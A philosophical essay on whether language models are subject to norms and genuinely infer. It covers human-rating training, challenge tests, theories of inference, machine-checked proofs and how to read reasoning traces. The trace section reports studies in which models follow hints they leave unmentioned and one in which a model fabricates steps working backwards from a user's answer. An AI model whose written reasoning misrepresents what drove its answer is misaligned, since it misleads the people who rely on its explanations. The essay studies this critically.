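The case against models depends heavily on how they learn. Sambrotta argues that adults bring a child into the practice of giving reasons by treating what she says as right or wrong. They treat her as committed to her claims, and they expect her to answer for them and correct herself. Developers only adjust a model until its outputs match a statistical pattern. Training with human ratings includes a kind of correction, but not the kind the child receives.

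The details of that training partly support the contrast. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each pair, as Arai and Tsugawa set it out, training tries to reduce

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the other answer and r the score from the reward model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt asks which planets have no moon, and the rater prefers "Mercury and Venus" to "Only Venus". If both answers score the same, the penalty is about 0.69. It is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher, and about 2.13 if that answer scores two points lower. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a further penalty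 for moving too far from the version they started with.

The formula doesn't include the rater's reason. A rater who prefers "Mercury and Venus" because it is true affects the reward model in the same way as one who prefers it because it is longer. A parent correcting a child, by contrast, can say, "No, that's orange. Red is more like your coat." The child learns that she was wrong and gets a comparison she can use to judge the next case.

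But much early correction of children contains no reasons either. A smile or a frown only signals approval or disapproval, and a one-year-old couldn't follow an explanation. Leighton describes a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". Everybody understands her, although she has no elaborate intentions about what her listener will recognise. She also doesn't recognise herself as bound by norms, so she falls short of Leighton's standard of norm-responsibility. If learning from approval alone could produce only regularities, no child would ever learn to give reasons.

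Sellars had an account of how children do get there. He distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but the duty to make it do so belongs to whoever looks after it. Likewise, a small child ought to say "red" in front of red things, and her parents have to bring this about. At that stage she needs no idea of a rule, and her behaviour matches the rule because people who understand it shaped her behaviour. Later she learns to criticise others and herself by the same rules, and becomes able to teach them.

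The early stage of this account fits post-training well, because developers and raters understand what a correct answer is and train the model until it gives correct answers. This is more than a regularity like the one in the pupil's numbers, since there is a fact about which pattern the trainers were aiming at. It is harder to say whether models can reach the later stage. Models already grade text. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rated how well passages matched the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But a grader that applies someone else's instructions, and whose grades are never questioned, is more like an examiner's assistant than a parent.

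Arai and Tsugawa go further and propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on training with human ratings. This gives the raters too much authority. If they all believed that Venus was the only planet without a moon, training would reinforce that answer, but it would still be false because Mercury has no moon either. A speaker who is subject to norms has to be able to say that everyone who trained her was wrong.

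Another difference is that parents treat a child as a speaker long before she fully is one. They ask her why she said something and wait for an answer. A rater choosing between two answers usually doesn't ask the model why it gave them. However, this difference lies in the trainers, and it could disappear without any change in the model, for instance if an office began asking its agent to explain its mistakes. Treating something as answerable can't be enough to make it so, since scolding a thermostat doesn't bring it into the space of reasons. So the origin of a model's behaviour in training doesn't settle whether the model is under norms. We also need to know what it does when someone holds it to what it has written.

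### Models under challenge

Brandom's account suggests a direct test in which a model makes a claim, is challenged on it, and has to repair its position. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad did this on a very small scale, asking Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends and examining its short answer as a set of commitments that could conflict. In two follow-up probes, Claude stayed coherent but did not clearly acknowledge the commitments it withdrew.

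One answer from one model can't support a general conclusion, but the result is useful for distinguishing a coherent position from an acknowledged change of position, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model first writes that only Venus lacks a moon and, after an objection, writes that Mercury and Venus both lack one. Its latest position is coherent, but unless it acknowledges that this contradicts its first answer, a user who relied on that answer doesn't learn that she should stop relying on it.

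A polite retraction is weak evidence by itself. Leighton imagines a user pointing out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model agrees, apologises and corrects itself, which Leighton attributes to raters' having rewarded such replies. The same habit would produce the same apology if the model had correctly said "Canberra" and the user insisted on "Sydney". The two cases together are much more informative than either alone, and a simple score can combine them:

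d = P(model drops its claim | good challenge) − P(model drops its claim | bad challenge)

A model that always gives in drops its claim after good and bad challenges alike, so d is 0. A model that never gives in also scores 0. One that drops its claim after 90% of good challenges and 20% of bad ones scores 0.7. The tester would have to word the bad challenges as confidently and in as much detail as the good ones, or the model could tell them apart by their style. She should also include challenges like the one about Cassini, which offer real evidence against a true claim. The right response to these is to keep the claim and account for the evidence.

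A high score would show that a model responds to the quality of a challenge, but not that it treats the claim as its own. To test this, the tester could give the model a false claim, attributing it to the model in half of the trials and to a stranger in the other half. Anyone who notices the error should reject the claim in both cases. But only the person who made the claim can withdraw it, and they should also reconsider any conclusions they drew from it.

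Leighton's requirements suggest a longer version of this test. A norm-responsible system would identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting one of its claims. Leighton argues that current systems don't do this, because a model can reason to one verdict on a dilemma and then, after a reset, reason to the opposite one without noticing any tension. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and a person with amnesia might do the same. Agents that keep records between sessions would be better subjects for the test. A tester could let an agent send a colleague a false claim about a delivery date and use that claim in two later plans, then show it the true date in an unrelated task. An agent that merely retrieves old text would use the new date from then on. An agent that kept track of its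 commitments would also write to the colleague and revise both plans without being asked.

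## Inference and association

People can give a good reason for a claim they reached some other way. Suppose an astronomer says that Venus doesn't shine by its own light. When a student asks why, she answers that Venus is a planet and no planet does. If she worked out her claim from those two facts, she made an inference, a move from one thought to another because the first supports the second. But she may have memorised the claim as a child and thought of the reason only when the student asked. In that case the name "Venus" brought the claim to mind by association, a move that rests only on a learned link.

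A language model that defends its claims well could likewise have reached them by inference or by association. The difference should show when the facts change. A system that inferred the claim about Venus would give it up on learning that Venus is a star, but a system that reached it by association would give it up only if it had also learned a link for that case.

### Three accounts of inference

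Philosophers disagree about how much an inference requires. One syllogism is enough to compare their accounts:

1. No planet shines by its own light.
2. Venus is a planet.
3. Therefore, Venus does not shine by its own light.

The most demanding account is Paul Boghossian's. He holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws the conclusion because of that. Ann meets this "taking condition" if she sees that the two premises settle the question and accepts the conclusion for that reason, but not if she believes the premises and the conclusion because she read each in a different book. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains that Boghossian connects taking with responsibility. Inferring is something Ann does, so others can hold her responsible for doing it badly.

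Taking can't just be accepting a further premise, such as "1 and 2 support 3". Ann would then have three premises and would need to take those three to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll raised this problem in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Boghossian denies that taking requires Ann to think about her own thoughts, but it is hard to say exactly what it does require.

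Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that most inferences involve no taking. They describe a simpler kind, the bare inferential transition, which can be fast and unconscious. A move from one mental state to another is a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

- both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence;
- the system's architecture contains a rule that fits both states because of how their parts are arranged, whatever the non-logical parts stand for;
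- no other factor intervenes to produce the move.

For the syllogism, the rule would be "No F is G, and x is F, so x is not G." If Ann's mind contains this rule, she will reach the conclusion about Venus without having any view about whether her premises support it. She will also move from "No dax is a wug" and "Tavi is a dax" to "Tavi is not a wug" without knowing what a dax or a wug is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say only that the rule would describe all the relevant moves if nothing went wrong, so a mind could have the rule and still break it most of the time.

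Cameron Buckner's account is the least demanding, because he wants it to cover animals and infants. On his view, an inference can be a judgement that a new case belongs with certain earlier ones because it resembles them. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, which can kill them with a kick, but he cites a group in the Selous Game Reserve that has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. Ann would reach her conclusion about Venus in a similar way if she judged that Venus resembles the planets she knows and so expected it to share this property with them. She would probably be less sure about a planet that looked very different, whereas the formal rule would treat both planets alike.

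On all three accounts, Ann needs more than a link between the ideas of Venus and reflected light. As Gottlieb and colleagues note, someone who associates "unscrupulous" with "lawyer" hasn't thereby judged that lawyers are unscrupulous. Buckner, however, regards inference as a refined form of association, so he doesn't draw a sharp line between the two.

### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use a claim about inference to argue that models don't think at all:

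1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

They call a thinker "rational" if it responds correctly to its evidence, which means that its premises must entail or confirm its conclusions in most cases. To defend the first step, they imagine something whose beliefs never support one another, and say it would be better to conclude that this thing isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one. They allow for ordinary human mistakes, including the biases psychologists have documented, because people still get most of their inferences right.

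In the second step, Stoljar and Zhang claim that a model's premises would always be about patterns among words. A model that inferred "Venus is a planet" from "The word 'planet' often follows 'Venus is a'" would be confusing a word with the thing it stands for. If its conclusions were also about words, it might infer correctly, but it would be reasoning only about words.

This step is open to doubt. A woman who reads in a newspaper that Venus is a planet also receives only words, but she doesn't confuse Venus with its name. Because she understands the sentence, her evidence is that Venus is a planet. A model could have the same evidence if its internal states can represent things outside the text, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue they can after suitable training.

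Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first step instead. They argue that an irrational system would have to be a thinker, because being irrational means making bad inferences, and inferring is a kind of thinking. An incorrect inference is still an inference, unlike "kosher bacon", which isn't bacon. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student inferred nothing.

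All three accounts allow for mistaken inferences. Someone can wrongly take a premise to support a conclusion, and a mind could contain a bad rule. A lioness could also wrongly judge that it is safe to attack a giraffe in a riverbed after a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap it.

But this reply doesn't refute Stoljar and Zhang. They can agree that bad inferences are inferences and still deny that anything could make almost only bad ones. Similarly, some coins are counterfeit, but there could be no counterfeits if there had never been genuine coins. To show that the first step is false, Gottlieb and colleagues need an example of a possible thinker that gets most of its inferences wrong.

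Their best candidate is a mind whose only rule is a fallacy, such as "If x is F, then x is G, and x is G, so x is F." It would conclude that the Moon is a planet because planets are round and the Moon is round. Millière and Buckner describe the rules in bare inferential transitions as aimed at preserving truth, which would exclude this rule, but the three conditions don't require that aim. Stoljar and Zhang would probably reply that such a mind couldn't have beliefs about the Moon. So the dispute is about whether a system must be mostly right about something to have thoughts about it.

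### Training as conditioning

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the argument from rationality, but they still doubt that models infer. They argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate. Their test is to ask what can change a move from one thought to another.

Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell will now make him feel sick, and it will still do so even if he learns that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk wasn't to blame. Two things can weaken such a link. In extinction, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell gradually stops after hearing it many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, a new reward or punishment works against the old habit, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues treat a move as probably associative if only these methods, not reasons, can change it directly.

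They then consider four ways to change what a model does.

| Method | Example | Classification by Gottlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" trains on text where that rarely happens, and stops | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "That's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
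| Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens | The answer to "Where is Paris?" varies more | An indirect change, like putting electrodes in a brain |
| Conversation | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

Gottlieb and colleagues compare low ratings with punishment only in the sense that a low score discourages an output, much as a shock discourages a dog from leaving the yard. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything.

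The first two rows of the table prove little by themselves, since children can also acquire general abilities through approval and disapproval alone. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer from scratch, and ordinary training produced a mechanism for binding values to variables. Learning that resembles conditioning can therefore produce more than associations. The test also requires that reasons cannot change the move, so the conclusion that models only associate depends on the last row.

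Gottlieb and colleagues agree that conversation is the hardest case for their view. A user might give a model the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, then ask what goes with 4. The model answers 9, apparently because it has worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this seems to be learning and doesn't look much like association. But they think the user can't give the model a reason, because its weights stay the same throughout the conversation.

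Their explanation relies on the difference between a reason that exists and a reason someone acts on. Vegetables are good for a man's health, which is a reason to eat them, but he may eat them only to please his parents. On the main theories, acting on a reason requires believing it or having some stronger relation to it, such as knowing it. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. Since a conversation doesn't change the weights, the model can't come to believe from one that Baltimore is not in Texas, so this can't become its reason for anything.

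They also consider whether a conversation might change a model's thinking rationally by directing its attention. They follow Susanna Siegel in replying that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference guides it. To use this idea, we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences, which is the original question.

### Analysis: reasoning without lasting beliefs

The fact that a model's weights stay unchanged during a conversation doesn't show that the model lacks reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts, but their argument about conversation covers only standing beliefs, which a system stores. It leaves open whether passing judgements can serve as reasons. This objection is an analysis of their argument, not a published reply or an experimental result.

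Suppose Ann can no longer form lasting memories. A friend tells her that no planet shines by its own light and that a body called Tavi is a planet. Ann concludes that Tavi doesn't shine by its own light. When her friend says that Tavi has turned out to be a star, Ann withdraws her conclusion. An hour later she remembers nothing about Tavi. She clearly reasoned from what her friend told her, even though she gained no lasting belief.

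A model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its activations do, and attention makes earlier activations available to later ones. If Ann's brief judgement that Tavi is a planet can be her reason, then a model's states can't be ruled out as reasons just because they are brief.

Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that Ann does form a belief, although it doesn't last. If so, a belief can be a temporary state, and the claim that a model's beliefs must depend entirely on what its weights store has less support.

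They could also reply that conversation changes only the thoughts the model starts from, and none of its ways of moving between thoughts. This is a better reply, but it applies to Ann too. Her friend's correction changes only one of her premises, and she can reason about Tavi by the same rules as before. Reasons usually work by changing premises in this way, and if they had to change someone's rules of reasoning, most good arguments wouldn't give anyone a reason.

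The lutefisk example also suggests that models may not be merely associating. The man's nausea looks like association because it persists after he learns about the poison. But a model that has answered that Tavi is dark will usually change its answer as soon as it is told that Tavi is a star, without any extinction or counterconditioning.

A model can give different answers to different inputs without making an inference, because any system that responds to its input can do this. Unchanged weights are compatible with both inference and association. Someone who accepts Buckner's account could agree that models only associate and still say that some of their associations are inferences. To determine whether a model made an inference, researchers have to examine what happens between the premises and the conclusion.

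### Evidence on logical reasoning

One way to test whether a model is inferring or associating is to keep the logical form of an argument fixed and change its subject. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between processes that depend on particular contents and processes that work the same way whatever the content. Continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule for inferring q from "If p, then q" and p works for any p and q.

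By this standard, people are not purely logical either. Compare two arguments:

- Every planet is round. Venus is round. So Venus is a planet.
- Every planet is round. The Moon is round. So the Moon is a planet.

Both have the same invalid form, but people are more likely to accept the one about Venus because they believe its conclusion. Familiar content can also help. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people miss the 7. People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult.

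In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models. Millière and Buckner report that models of the time judged syllogisms and similar problems more accurately when the logic agreed with what is true or plausible, and made humanlike mistakes when the two conflicted. The models were also less confident about problems that took people longer to answer. These effects show that the models weren't simply applying a formal rule, but they don't show that the models lacked one, just as the same mistakes don't show that people lack one.

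Studies of the insides of networks give more direct evidence that a formal process and a content-based one can coexist. According to Millière and Buckner, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can form a circuit, or part of the network, that solves syllogisms regardless of their subject. But knowledge about the world in other parts of the network can override this circuit, particularly when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. For example, "Every planet is a star" and "Venus is a planet" entail that Venus is a star, but a model's knowledge of Venus may make it more likely to call the argument invalid.

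On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a rule can be part of a system's architecture even if it is sometimes overridden. When knowledge about Venus changes the answer, the transition isn't a bare inferential one, because another factor has intervened, but transitions without such interference may still be. Millière and Buckner leave this open because nobody has shown that the states involved have the sentence-like structure the account requires.

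In *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues looked for logical form in activations on a larger scale. They had GPT-5 write versions of 30 patterns of argument, each 8 to 16 steps long, on 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They ran the resulting 2,430 arguments through several small models and averaged the activation vectors of the tokens in each step, so that each argument became a path through activation space.

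A two-dimensional example shows what the researchers compared. Suppose an argument about weather passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an argument about sports with the same logic passes through (10, 5), (11, 5) and (11, 6). The two paths are far apart, but subtracting each point from the next gives (1, 0) and then (0, 1) for both. The paths also bend equally sharply. The researchers measured this curvature by drawing a circle through three consecutive points and dividing 1 by its radius. Both circles have a radius of about 0.71, so the curvature is about 1.41.

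The table gives the average similarities for one model, Qwen3 0.6B. For the last column, the researchers put the steps of each argument in a random order.

| What they compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Change from one step to the next | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

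An argument's position depends mostly on its language, while the shape of its path depends more on its logic. The other models gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn logical structure from predicting text.

The data support the weaker conclusion that the activations contain information about the form of an argument, but not that the models use it to draw conclusions. Arguments that share a pattern also share a rhetorical shape, for instance by making a supposition in the third step and dropping it in the seventh. Shuffling the steps destroys that shape along with the logic. A better comparison would change one step so that the argument became invalid but still read smoothly. The researchers also measured models reading arguments, not producing them. They didn't alter the activations to see what would happen, and they say they can't relate their measures to whether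 a model's answers are correct.

### Whether a Markov process can reason

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that no such finding would justify calling what models do "reasoning". A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens, say L, and the probabilities for the next token depend on those tokens alone:

P(next token | last L tokens)

This makes it a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on its present state. Højer argues that training makes these probabilities match the patterns in the training text but doesn't guarantee that they conform to logic. On this view, when a model seems to reason, it is reproducing regularities in its data. Højer prefers to call this "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, which doesn't require one thought to support another.

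A system can be a Markov process and still reason, because its present state can contain all the premises of an argument and every step so far. A proof-checking program, for example, follows logical rules strictly, and its next state depends only on its present one. A language model can't store its probabilities in a table, just as it couldn't store Blockhead's list of conversations, so the network has to compute them by some more general method. Describing the model as a Markov process doesn't specify what that method is.

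The missing guarantee isn't decisive either, since nothing guarantees that people will be logical. Højer does propose a useful way to measure how far a model falls short. Its probabilities should hardly change when we reword a problem without changing the logic. Suppose a model reads the two premises about Venus and gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" 0.05 when we ask whether Venus shines by its own light. When we reverse the order of the premises, it gives 0.80 and 0.20. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the differences:

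½ (|0.95 − 0.80| + |0.05 − 0.20|) = 0.15

A perfectly logical system would score 0. Højer thinks a low score would show only that the model is stable. But if the score stayed low across thousands of unfamiliar arguments, and the answers changed correctly whenever the logic changed, these results would be hard to explain without some process that responds to logical form.

### Proofs by machine

The strongest behavioural evidence that models can handle long chains of logic comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on a Claude model rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports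 that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines containing about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

A second run took 28.7 hours. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), Anthropic gave 1,000 agents an outline of the proof, 59 intermediate results to prove, and 47 lemmas from the earlier run. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, at under 1%. About 750 agents then split the theorem into 2,418 smaller problems, up to ten levels deep, and proved it.

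These runs followed an existing proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though it shows what formalisation can now do. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no proof to follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The Lean version had about 17.4 million lines, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that it soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

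Once Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem is justified no matter who or what found the proof. People don't have to know anything about how Claude works, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the standard version.

A person can accept a proof without understanding it. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian report on comments by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, says that fully understanding the new proofs could take years of study. By Boghossian's standard, someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis today because Lean accepted the proof is inferring it from the fact that a reliable program approved the proof, not from the axioms of mathematics.

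Claude could in principle have suggested each step by association and relied on Lean to reject the invalid ones. A model's guesses aren't random, since training on mathematics could link kinds of problem with kinds of lemma. Mathematicians have hunches of this sort too. Random guessing would be hopeless, because Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help the proof. If a proof took 50 steps and each offered ten valid moves, only one of them useful, there would be 10⁵⁰ paths to try.

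The proofs are therefore good evidence against the view that models only repeat familiar text, but weaker evidence that they infer. Gottlieb and colleagues add a reason for caution about any argument from abilities. Seeing involves inference, because the brain must work out an object's shape from ambiguous light, but the visual system makes that inference, not the person. Similarly, a team of agents with a proof checker might make inferences that no single model in the team makes.

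The text that Claude wrote during the first run gives some idea of how it reached its conclusions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a passage about a number called h, which counts the classes of a certain algebraic object. Claude first wrote that h was 1, then checked this against a formula that requires h fractions of the form 1/n to add up to 5/12. No single fraction of that form equals 5/12, so h can't be 1. Claude then recalled a fact about the number 11 that gives h = 2, which fits because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Claude seems to have reached its first answer through a faulty association and corrected it by inference.

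In another passage, a second agent pointed out that one of Claude's claims about certain functions was false. Claude checked the objection, agreed, and gave up its planned proof of a theorem, but noted that the theorem might still be true. An agent that merely associated objections with retractions would have been more likely to give up the theorem too. However, Claude chose most of these passages, and Anthropic didn't check the mathematics in them. It is also unclear how closely such text reflects the process that produced the next step.

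This uncertainty does little harm when a model proves a theorem, because Lean checks the result. Most of a model's conclusions have no such check. If a model reads a scan and a referral letter and writes that the patient has arthritis, no program can confirm that the diagnosis follows from the evidence. The patient's doctor needs to know whether the model based the diagnosis on the scan or repeated what the letter suggested, but may have only the model's written reasoning to judge by.

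## Interpreting a model's written reasoning

Suppose the model writes, "The scan shows narrowed joints and small growths of bone, so the patient has arthritis." The doctor can ask whether these findings justify the diagnosis. She can answer that from the scan and her knowledge of joints, without any information about the model. She can also ask whether the findings explain why the model gave the diagnosis. If the model would have written "arthritis" whatever the scan showed, because the letter suggested it, then the findings don't explain its diagnosis, even though they justify it.

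A sentence can also explain an answer without justifying it. "The letter says arthritis, so I will too" might accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but it gives the doctor no reason to believe that answer beyond the letter she has already read.

For this patient, a doctor who can read scans needs only the justification, but she needs the explanation to predict how well the model will do with the next patient, whose letter may be wrong.

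### Three ways to read a trace

A reasoning trace could be a set of claims addressed to a reader, like the steps of an argument in a textbook. It could be the working itself, like the numbers someone writes down during long multiplication, which help them get the answer even if nobody else reads them. Or it could be text with no fixed relation to the reasons for the answer or to its causes.

| Reading of the trace | What an interpreter may conclude | Suitable check |
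|---|---|---|
| Claims addressed to a reader | The trace offers reasons for the answer, which may be good or bad | Find out whether the claims are true and support the answer |
| The working itself | The written steps helped produce the answer | Change a step and see whether the answer changes to match |
| Text with no fixed relation to reasons or causes | Nothing, from the trace alone | Check the answer by other means |

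In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues defend the third reading. They point out that developers usually reward a model for correct answers without directly rewarding or penalizing the trace. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained this way, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and retraining it to write readable ones made its answers less accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may sometimes read like sound reasoning, but think users can't rely on this. In a study they report, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the trace or a summary of the trace.

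These are good reasons not to treat traces as claims addressed to a reader, especially since the companies behind the leading models show users only summaries. They are weaker reasons against the second reading, because calculations on paper can be untidy and mix two languages and still be useful.

### Hints that traces leave out

The doctor could find out whether the letter matters by giving the model the same scan with a different letter. Researchers run a similar test with multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

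Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, a written hint moved the model to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
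| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests its score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed. A user therefore can't judge from a single percentage how far to trust a model's traces.

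The score also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, accepting any trace with suitable keywords gave a score of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor, dismiss the opinion, and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. So a doctor who finds the letter mentioned in a trace still doesn't know how much it affected the diagnosis.

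Keyword checks found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young calls this suppression, but the questions asked for a single option, and people don't normally list their influences when they answer a quiz. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Studies of this kind are good evidence that traces omit real influences on the answer, because the hint is the only thing the researchers changed. They don't show that the steps in the trace had no effect on the answer, since a model could rely on a hint it never mentions and also on every step it writes.

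### When a model needs its trace

Some problems take more steps than a transformer can do in a single pass, because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token.

In a chain of assignments like "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", each variable after the first takes its value from the one before. A network with 80 layers that followed one link per layer couldn't follow 200 links in one pass, but it could follow 70, write down the value it had reached, and continue from there. A better method might cover several links per layer, but many kinds of problem would still have a length at which the network has to write down intermediate results. Even Højer, who objects to calling what models do "reasoning", cites a proof that writing a trace lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

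The simplest way to test whether a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer is to have the model answer without writing any. If it can solve the problem only when it writes out its reasoning, the reasoning probably helps. If it gives the same answer either way, it may not have needed the steps it wrote.

A model that needs a trace may still not use each step as a reader would expect. Researchers test this by editing the trace. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adding these to get 408. A tester changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the altered figure. If it points out the mistake and answers 408, it read the figure and checked it. If it answers 408 without comment, it may have ignored the figure or silently corrected it. The tester should also check that rewording the trace without changing the figures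 doesn't affect the answer.

Young reports that Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited Claude models' written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. The reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tried a cruder edit on a larger scale. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, one answer almost always appeared, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then began the reasoning trace with an instruction to leave that answer out, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself. This reduced the share of lists containing the expected answer from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the wording.

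The experiment shows that text in a trace can strongly affect an answer. But the inserted sentences were close to orders ("I must avoid Einstein"), and obeying an order is different from using an intermediate result. Changing an intermediate result from 68 to 78 is a better test of whether the model uses the trace to work out its answer.

A trace can pass that test and still mislead. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. Researchers who examined its internal steps found that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's steps led to the new one. Someone who changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the trace might well have seen the final answer change to match, and concluded that the cosine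 explained it. A model could treat the doctor's letter the same way, describing the scan as showing whatever the suggested diagnosis requires. To catch this, the doctor has to change the letter as well as the trace.

### Right answers after invalid traces

Even when writing a trace improves a model's answers, the meaning of the trace may not be what helps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces in the training data recorded the steps of a standard search method called A*. For each square it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the number remaining, h:

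f = g + h

A* explores the square with the lowest total of g, the number of steps taken to reach it, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. The estimate ignores walls and counts the columns and rows between the square and the goal. Suppose the path starts at (2, 2) and the goal is at (5, 4). The square to the right, (3, 2), has g = 1 and h = 2 + 2, for a total of 5. The square to the left, (1, 2), has g = 1 and h = 4 + 2, for a total of 7. A* therefore explores the right-hand square first. Because these rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

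A network trained on correct search records (traces) solved 79.9% of new mazes, compared with 10.0% for one trained without traces. The researchers trained another network on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace from a different one. That network never produced a valid trace but solved 83.3% of new mazes. On a second kind of maze, which could contain loops, the network trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

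The researchers then trained the networks further, rewarding only correct paths. On the second kind of maze, the network first trained on correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first kind, nearly all its traces stayed valid. Rewarding only answers can therefore make valid traces less common, but it doesn't always.

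These results show that a trace can help without stating relevant steps. A search record from another maze can't store intermediate results about the maze being solved. It may help by giving the network more tokens at which to compute, since attention can use the activations at those tokens whatever the words are.

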